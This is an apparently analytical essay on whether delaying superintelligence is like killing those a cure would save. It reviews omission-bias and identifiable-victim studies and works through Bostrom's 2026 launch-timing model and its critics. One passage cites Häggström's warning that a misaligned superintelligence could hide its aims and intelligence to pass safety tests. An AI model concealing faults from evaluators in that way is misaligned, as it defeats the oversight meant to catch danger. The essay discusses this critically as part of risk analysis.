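The net was already under the falling man and the surgeon was already operating, so in both cases a rescue was under way. Timolol in 1981 was close to this, since the drug existed, trials had shown that it worked, and the manufacturer wanted to sell it. Rentosertib is further from it, because nobody yet knows whether it saves lives. Banning the AI systems that Amodei hopes for is even less like removing the net, because those systems would have to work and then find drugs, which would then have to succeed in trials.

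Some of this distance, such as distance in time, should make no difference. Somebody who blocks a road today is responsible if the blockage stops an ambulance next year. Uncertainty matters, but the formula for deaths from delay already includes it as p, the chance that the technology works. Reducing the total again because the cures are speculative would count the same doubt twice.

The distance affects what patients can demand of other people. They can reasonably demand that nobody keep a finished drug from them. A demand that nobody hinder any research that might one day lead to a drug goes much further, because taxes, planning rules and immigration laws all hinder some research. If every such delay were a killing, nearly every government would be killing people all the time. So "preventing a rescue" describes the delay of timolol fairly well and a pause on AI only loosely, even though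 the pause might result in far more deaths.

### Experiments on acting and not acting

Perhaps people distinguish doing from allowing only because of a psychological quirk. The best-known evidence comes from *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), in which Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic gave their child a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate.

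If a disease would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept a vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. According to Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, most participants set their limit well below 9. Those who showed this reluctance would tolerate about 5 on average, and some would tolerate no risk at all. If the vaccine killed 6 in 10,000 and the parents of a million children refused it, 1,000 children would die instead of 600.

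Baron and Ritov call this omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from an act more severely than the same or greater harm from a failure to act. They consider it a bias because it prevents people from achieving their own goals. That argument is persuasive for these parents, because the same child faces both risks and they presumably want the child to live. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether the vaccine studies show this bias. But the answers seem to reflect real behaviour. *Nudging Immunity*, an article on vaccination in schools, describes a study in which adults who showed the bias in imaginary cases were also less likely to take a free flu vaccine.

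In a related experiment from 1991, a tennis player named John knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, the opponent chooses the dressing himself and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and the other 23 saw no difference.

Later work supports a moderate version of the finding. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, a replication database entry, records that an experiment from the 1991 study was successfully repeated in 2020 with 313 people. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of blame than for decisions, and there was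 some sign that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished.

*Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* extends the point to new technology. People may worry that a drug to improve doctors' concentration will disturb the doctors' sleep, while overlooking the patients whom tired doctors already harm. Joy's critics could make the same argument about nanotechnology.

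However, one of Ritov and Baron's results suggests that more than bias is involved. Participants' reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when they heard that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu. Ritov and Baron suggest that this encouraged people to add the two kinds of death together. The result also fits an ordinary moral objection to killing one child to save another, and that objection is not obviously a mistake.

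### Experiments on identified victims

The invisibility of the victims might be a separate source of bias. In 1987 eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well, and Americans sent her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, noted that the same resources could have saved hundreds of children through preventive care, and tested why people respond more strongly to identifiable victims.

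The researchers asked 127 people about pairs of imaginary risks. In one pair, one road safety programme would save all 25 people who die each year at a particular interchange, and the other would save 25 of the 50,000 who die each year on roads across the United States. Among the 86 people who rated the programmes separately, 44 gave the interchange programme a higher priority and 13 a lower one. Of the 41 who compared them directly, 21 chose the interchange programme, 3 chose the national one and 17 called them equal. Describing a victim in more detail made no significant difference.

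In a second study, visitors to Pittsburgh's airport imagined running a hospital and turning down an expensive measure with a 0.1 percent chance of saving a child from lead poisoning. They felt more responsible when the measure was a treatment for a child already in the hospital than when it was a screening programme and an anonymous child later died. But the two studies together suggested that the main cause was the share of the group at risk that could be saved, which is 100 percent when the group is one girl in a well.

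If that is right, the bias does not clearly favour restraint or speed. Extinction would kill everyone, so people might give it more weight than the same number of deaths spread among the sick. A campaigner against ageing could answer that ageing eventually kills nearly everyone who doesn't die of something else. Jenni and Loewenstein thought the choice of group was often just a matter of framing, so they advised against using it in most public policy.

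Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to isolate the effect of identifying a victim by giving no information about the person. In a laboratory game with 76 students, some lost $10 by drawing a card, and those who kept their $10 could share it with one of the losers, whose identity nobody ever learned. Givers who drew the loser's number before deciding how much to share gave an average of $3.42, while those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

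In a field study, 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh earned $5 for taking a survey and then received a letter asking them to help the charity Habitat for Humanity build a house for one of four families. They gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it had not yet chosen, though neither version of the letter named the family. The victims of a delayed cure are even less definite than the unchosen family, because nobody will ever find out who they were.

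These results have not held up as well as those on omission. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic studied how careful thought affects donations to identified and statistical victims in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 and found no evidence that people favour identified victims, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several experiments in which a picture of a child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate.

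A 2016 analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05, so identification explained about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in responses. Maier and colleagues adjusted those results for unpublished studies and got almost exactly zero. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that their statistical method can pull estimates of real effects towards zero. But even without the adjustment, a correlation of 0.05 is too small to explain why societies neglect millions of deaths.

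The weak results do less to undermine the complaint about drug regulators, because that complaint depends on whom Congress and the press blame after a mistake, not on how much people at an airport give to charity.

### What a bias can show

If people neglect the victims of delay because they cannot picture them, a government should make a point of counting those deaths, as Kazman wanted the FDA to do. But counting them does not settle whether preventing a cure is like killing. Similarly, a juror who has too little sympathy for an absent victim should pay more attention to the victim, but must still decide whether the defendant killed anyone.

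Omission bias is more relevant to the question of responsibility, but calling it a bias assumes that people care only about outcomes. *Nudging Immunity* accepts that such preferences are not necessarily irrational and that people might keep them after careful reflection. The parents who refuse the vaccine seem to fail by their own standards. A doctor who will not kill one patient to provide organs for five others does not fail in that way, though an experiment that counted only deaths would class both refusals as the same error.

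Wording can bias people too. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. When that option was described as 400 people dying, only 22 percent chose it. Barnett's critic objected to the word "harm" because it implies that regulators would be morally responsible for the deaths, which puts an extra burden on supporters of regulation. The critic suggested saying instead that regulation "carries a cost of human lives". This wording still uses Barnett's preferred policy as the baseline for measuring losses, but it is a fairer starting point and doesn't change the number of deaths.

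Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that people's moral judgement of an act affects whether they see it as doing or allowing harm. Somebody who already thinks a pause is wrong may call it killing for that reason, in which case the label adds nothing to the argument.

### Equal lives and unequal risks

The strongest case for counting statistical deaths equally is that each will be the death of a particular person, even though nobody knows in advance, for example, which child will catch the flu. If a vaccine halves every child's risk, refusing it for fear of the children it would visibly harm gives every child a worse chance, including those children. Parents may spend all they have on their own child, but an official who spends the health budget on one child in the news is using money that could have saved several others.

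McMahan took this reasoning further. He considered a case in which one must kill one person to save two, and asked whether the way somebody acts on a single occasion can matter more than the whole of the extra life that would be lost by refusing. Anyone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it has to answer yes, at least sometimes.

Quinn's reason for answering yes was that if others may injure or kill a person whenever they stand to gain more than the person loses, then the person's body belongs to the community. Kamm offers an example in which everyone starts out healthy. Poisonous snakes are about to reach a town, and a driver is taking five people to hospital for an antidote. The driver can arrive in time only by running over somebody who is blocking the road. Driving on seems wrong, even though five deaths are worse than one.

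In the case of AI, this reasoning favours restraint. A developer whose system kills people is in the position of the driver, while a government that stops the developer is at worst preventing a rescue. If building a superintelligence five years sooner would prevent every death in those years but add one percentage point to the risk of extinction, it would save about 310 million people and kill an expected 80 million, so a simple count favours building it sooner. But if it were built later, an 85-year-old might have a 40 percent chance of dying in those five years, and a ten-year-old a 0.1 percent chance. Building it sooner would change both risks to 1 percent, which is much safer for the older person but ten times as dangerous for the child, who could have waited for the cure.

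This objection can't rule out every imposed risk. Few people would ban ambulances from speeding through towns, though they occasionally hit somebody. But an ambulance adds very little to anyone's risk, and almost everyone may need one at any age. Hurrying AI would resemble the ambulance if it added one chance in a million to the child's risk. If it added one in a hundred, it would be much closer to Kamm's driver, and the 310 million people it might save would not change what it does to the child.

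## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper left open how people alive today should weigh a catastrophe against dying of old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counted only existing people and calculated that launching a superintelligence could lengthen their lives on average even if it was quite likely to kill them all. He also found that waiting for it to become safer often made sense, but usually for less than ten years.

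Yudkowsky and Soares had called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replied that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He preferred to compare building superintelligence to a heart patient's decision about a bypass operation, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI had done. Without the operation, the patient might live for several months, but the small daily risk of death adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many healthy years. Waiting for a better surgeon might help if the patient survives the wait.

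The analogy makes haste look more attractive than Bostrom's own figures do. The heart patient has months to live, whereas the average person in his calculation has 40 years. The patient also makes the decision and risks only their own life.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model offers only two choices, launching a superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left (roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

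(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97 percent.

The general version also allows for better or worse lives:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the mortality hazard without superintelligence and m1 is the hazard after a successful launch, while q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life in each case. Life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so a person can expect q0 ÷ m0 quality-adjusted years without a launch and q1 ÷ m1 after a successful one. Launching is better if q1 ÷ m1, multiplied by the chance of success, is larger than q0 ÷ m0. With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and equal quality, the highest acceptable chance of failure is again 97 percent.

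The limit is so high because the potential gain in years of life is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because it cured many diseases but did not affect ageing, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

The model also assumes that everyone would get the longer lifespan. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might get it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours. If one person in a hundred lived for 1,400 years and nothing changed for the rest, the limit on acceptable risk would be 25 percent.

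Another reader, cousin_it, pointed out that failure could be worse than death, for instance if powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model counts every failure only as death. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the limit would drop to 49 percent.

### When waiting pays

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe falls at a constant proportional rate k. If everyone waits one more year, three things change:

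- A share m0 of the population dies of ordinary causes. A launch now would have saved a fraction 1 − x of them, for 1 ÷ m1 years each, so the loss is m0 × (1 − x) ÷ m1.
- The risk falls by k × x, which is worth k × x ÷ m1.
- People live through the extra year itself, which is worth 1.

Waiting therefore pays as long as

k × x ÷ m1 + 1 > m0 × (1 − x) ÷ m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in x gives

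x > (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + k)

So people should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch once it falls that far. If k is zero, the threshold is 1 − m1 ÷ m0, the same 97 percent as in the simpler model.

The reasoning is exact only for very short waits, so Bostrom used calculus. If x0 is the risk today, expected remaining life with a launch after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − x0e^(−kt)) ÷ m1

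The part before the plus sign is the life people can expect before the launch. The rest is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years that follow. E(t) is largest when

t = ln[x0 × (m0 + k) ÷ (m0 − m1)] ÷ k

This is exactly how long the risk takes to fall from x0 to the threshold, so the two methods agree.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current value each year. Then k is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and the threshold is 0.0243 ÷ 0.130, or about 19 percent. The risk falls to that level in 9.4 years, which matches Bostrom's table. Launching at once would give an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting 9.4 years would give about 910. Waiting 40 years, until the risk was below 1 percent, would give only about 540, because most people would have died before the launch.

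| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20 percent | Wait if it starts at 50 percent | Wait if it starts at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 93 percent | none | none | 17 years |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | none | none | 31 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
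| 90 percent | 1 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The paper misprints the table's 31 years as 14.3, an error a LessWrong reader found by rerunning the model. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a few years are enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting mostly leads to more deaths.

Following the model would not mean waiting forever, because the risk falls during the wait. The same reader worried that it would, since anyone who ran the model again a year later would get the same advice to wait. But after one year in the example, the risk has fallen to 45 percent and the remaining wait is 8.4 years.

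A more serious problem is the death rate. Bostrom turned a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant hazard of 2.5 percent a year, but only about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, because most people are still young. The rule for waiting depends on how many people will die in the next year, so it should use the lower figure. With m0 at 0.8 percent, the example's threshold falls from 19 percent to 6, and the wait grows from 9 years to 19. The people now alive would age during the wait, so 1 percent may be fairer, which gives a threshold of 8 percent and a wait of 17 years. The waits in the paper are therefore too short, in this example by nearly half, but the 97 percent limit for launching now or never is unaffected because it depends only on total life expectancy.

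Brain preservation would also lengthen the wait. Several readers complained that the paper ignores it, and Bostrom replied that existing methods may well be good enough but hardly anyone uses them. If later medicine could revive half of those who died while waiting, the relevant hazard would be half of Bostrom's 2.5 percent. The threshold would then be 10 percent and the wait 15 years.

### Impatience, better lives and dislike of risk

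Bostrom next added three refinements, one on top of another. For a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they change the result as follows:

| What the model includes | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| Also a 3 percent yearly discount on the future | 11.3 years | 15 percent |
| Also life twice as good after the launch | 6.7 years | 25 percent |
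| Also a smaller value for each extra year | 8.4 years | 21 percent |

Discounting means caring less about benefits the further off they are. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. In the choice between launching now and never launching, this cuts the acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent. The wait in the table changes much less because waiting only postpones the longer life.

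The better life would be after the launch, the more people lose by waiting. But even if life became infinitely good, people in this example would still wait about three and a half years, because they can enjoy it only if they survive the launch.

The last refinement accounts for risk aversion. Few people, Bostrom wrote, would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He used a curve from health economics on which doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with those preferences would refuse a fair coin but accept one that came up heads 60 percent of the time. Many people would surely demand better odds. If someone insisted on 90 percent and did not discount the future, the limit on acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would be about 42 percent, compared with 93 percent on Bostrom's curve.

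### A short pause once the system exists

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate. Bostrom thought it more likely that safety research would speed up once a system capable of superintelligence existed, since researchers could then test and adjust the real thing and use it to help them. After a while the easier problems would run out. In one of his eight scenarios, a risk that starts at 50 percent falls like this:

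| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| First work on the real system | 3.6 months | 70 percent | 21 percent |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25 percent | 15 percent |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 10 percent | 9 percent |
| Very slow progress | no limit | 2 percent | |

The best plan in this scenario is to finish the system, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 15 percent. Bostrom summed up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Waiting five more years would cut the risk by only six percentage points, while 12 percent of the population would die in that time at the death rate he assumes.

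The pause is short largely because of how Bostrom defined the stages. The recommended pauses cluster at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, the points where he assumed progress slows. Researchers can reasonably expect to learn more from a real system than from its predecessors, but nobody knows whether the rapid progress would last three months or three years.

Bostrom also considered letting developers speed up the first stage, and found that in many scenarios they should. If the risk starts at 50 percent and early safety research cuts it by only 5 percent a year, the best plan is to skip all five years of that research, build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch is then 26 percent instead of 20. This result relies on the questionable assumption that the burst of progress is equally large no matter how little researchers have prepared for it. If they need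 those five years to learn what to test, skipping them would waste much of the pause.

Another version of the model adds safety tests. The finished system's risk is unknown, so Bostrom gives equal weight to seven possible values from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. One test at the start would lower the estimated risk to about 20 percent if the system passed and raise it to about 80 percent if it failed. The best policy is therefore to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, rather than on a fixed date. In the scenario in the table, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent.

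These tests cannot be fooled, but a real system might hide its faults. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, warns that a misaligned superintelligence may know enough about its situation to conceal its aims and intelligence. The most dangerous systems might then pass most often, so a pass would be weak evidence of safety.

Finally, the best length for the pause depends on the death rate at the time. Bostrom thought near-superintelligent AI was more likely to raise death rates at first, through new weapons for example, than to lower them, because new medicines need long trials. Higher death rates would favour a shorter pause. But if some other treatment for ageing arrived, or was clearly on its way, people could wait much longer. For a system that is ready now with a 95 percent risk, the best pause grows from 6 years to 25 if mortality drops to the level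 Bostrom expects from superintelligence. One reader objected that Bostrom had examined the rate of safety progress in detail but never estimated the chance of another treatment for ageing. The objection is fair, because a good chance of one within 20 years could change the advice for everybody under 60.

### The old, the sick and the young

The best launch date for an individual can differ from the best date for the average person. Suppose again that the risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Somebody with a life expectancy of five years has a hazard of 20 percent and a threshold of 65 percent, so the best launch date for that person is today. A 20-year-old with a hazard of 0.1 percent has a threshold of about 0.3 percent, which would rise with age. Bostrom added that people who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain.

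Prioritarians hold that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argued that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and cannot wait for better odds. A prioritarian could reply that the young are worse off because they have lived fewer years. Bostrom answered by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment. There is only one dose, which would keep either of them alive until 50. He wrote that it seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old merely for having lived less so far. He thought it more sensible to compare whole lifespans, and in rich countries people around 80 can expect the shortest lifespans, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress.

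Bostrom conceded that if a life is complete at about seventy, the case against a launch is strong, because the old would gain little and the young could lose most of their lives. He thought this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cited a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows how much these patients valued staying alive, but not that a year at 85 matters as much as a year at 15 when a single decision puts both at risk.

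### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom advised readers not to focus on the exact numbers, and wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He treated the launch as a single event, although a real system would probably spread through the economy gradually. He set aside what he called "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds. He also left the impersonal view for a later paper, which he said he might never write.

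In Bostrom's summary of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same small risk of extinction every year. At 1 percent a year, for example, the total risk reaches about 10 percent after ten years and 33 percent after forty. The planner can limit this total only by switching the AI off, whereas people in Bostrom's model take one large risk that they can reduce by waiting.

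The answer in Jones's model depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. A rich person gains little from more money but would lose a comfortable life in a catastrophe, so the planner soon has reason to stop. But if the AI also lowers mortality, the planner can accept a much larger total risk. In both models, longer life can justify far more danger than greater wealth can.

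### Future generations

In a reply to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the choice of moral view settles the answer before the calculation begins. Under a theory that ignores future people, he wrote, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for any slim chance of immortality. He thought the paper often stated its conclusions as though they held on any moral view, for example when it called surgery the appropriate analogy.

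Bostrom replied that he did not think the person-affecting view was correct, all things considered. He compared moral uncertainty to a parliament in which several theories have seats, and thought it useful to learn how each would vote. He also argued that governments behave more as if only their living citizens mattered than as if all possible future people counted equally, since they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for current voters and leave their debts to later generations.

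Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said they still care to some extent. He thought almost any politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily. Another reader replied that people's ordinary behaviour, including falling birth rates, shows little concern for the distant future. The reader also cited a survey in which participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

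Even a little concern for later generations changes the result. The reader who found the misprint asked what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for their sake. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Average life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The same sacrifice adds at least four years in every case in Bostrom's first table of waits. So the person-affecting view supports a fast launch only in a strict form that few people hold.

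### What people want and whether anyone asks them

Häggström regards Bostrom as one of the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, and was shocked by the paper. He argued that most people do not want what it maximizes. He guessed that if people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would think the question mad rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He had no survey to support this guess, and people in a cancer ward might answer differently. But the paper has no survey to support its view either. Its evidence about how people value extra years comes from studies of ordinary lifespans, and 1,400 years is far outside their range.

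The AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly complained on LessWrong that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he had considered concern for relatives. He thought its effects roughly cancel, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents. His reply covers living relatives, but not the wish for humanity to continue.

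Häggström's other objection is that Bostrom did not discuss consent, an omission he found shockingly elitist. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds a superintelligence. He would not require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom had told Kulveit that the patient presumably decides about the surgery, and that an analysis of the risks can inform the decision whoever ought to make it.

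Bostrom is right that somebody can calculate a risk without claiming the authority to impose it. But his surgery analogy makes consent hard to ignore. A surgeon would be wrong to operate on a competent patient against the patient's will, even if the operation added years to the patient's life, and a launch would impose its risks on eight billion people at once. A majority vote could not fully solve this. If the majority chose to launch, those who voted against it would face the risk anyway, and if the majority chose to wait, some of the dying would lose their only chance. A vote would still be much better than leaving the choice to one company, whose leaders might gain fame and fortune from a successful launch but not from waiting.

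Häggström also suspected that Bostrom's caveats would work as a "deniability clause", letting Bostrom disown the advice while others acted on it. Kulveit likewise expected people to quote the surgery analogy and forget the assumptions. A newsletter item by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, is some early evidence for this. Clark (2026) covered the paper in *Import AI 445* on 16 February 2026, under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". His subheading did add that a pause might make sense at the very end, but Bostrom had denied that the analysis supported any policy by itself.

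### Killing 97 percent for the sake of 3

The reader who had rerun the model also proposed a test of the 97 percent limit, in which a superintelligence is certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and gives the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people have now, so this is an improvement by the standard of the simple model, though nearly everyone would find it appalling. Bostrom had himself written in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies.

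The reader also argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse than the certain killing of 97 percent of humanity, because the surviving 3 percent could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody. Anyone who rejects the certain killing and cares at all about the future should therefore reject the gamble. The argument applies to the later models too, in which people accept smaller risks. If the risk started at 50 percent and fell by 5 percent a year, for example, people would launch when it reached 32 percent. The expected deaths would be the same as from killing about a third of humanity.

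Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He also saw possible reasons to treat the cases differently. Killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. The killing would also leave some people with enormously long lives and others dead, while in his gamble everyone shares the same fate.

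These are good reasons to condemn the killing, but they do little to make the gamble attractive. In both cases each person gives up about 40 years for a 3 percent chance of 1,400. Most people would refuse that even if nobody else were involved, so the objection is useful because it shows that average years are a poor measure of what people want. At 32 percent the answer is less obvious, since a person of 80 might accept and a parent of small children might not.

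### Whether a pause would do harm

The models assume that somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom therefore listed ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. It might come too early and use up people's patience. Work might move to less careful developers, secret programmes or the military. Enforcement might require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards dangerously abrupt. A temporary pause might also become permanent, because the people in charge are rarely very old or very sick and could always find it prudent to wait a little longer. On the person-affecting view, a permanent ban would forfeit all the benefits of superintelligence.

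A supporter of a pause replied on LessWrong that many of these describe a failed pause, because nobody has really paused if work continues elsewhere or chips and algorithms keep improving. The supporter also pointed out that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without having created a global tyranny, and thought large data centres would be no harder to control. On this view, a serious pause would have no fixed length and would end when the world agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking.

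The comparison with nuclear material is a good answer to the fear of totalitarianism, at least while advanced AI needs enormous data centres, but it would be weaker if dangerous models could run on ordinary computers. Calling the other problems failures does not remove them, because anyone who proposes a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail and what would happen then. Stopping improvements in algorithms as well as large training runs would mean policing ideas, which is much harder than inspecting data centres. If the pause ends only when the world agrees, a few determined governments could keep it going for decades.

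Bostrom worried least about a pause in which a leading developer uses its head start to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new law and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But in early 2026 he thought it was unclear who was ahead, and he put the lead at a few months. That might cover the first 3.6 months of work on the real system in his scenario, but not the 1.3 years he calculated to be best. A pause that long would require rivals to stop too, through an agreement among companies or governments, which would bring back many of the dangers on his list. He suggested that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.
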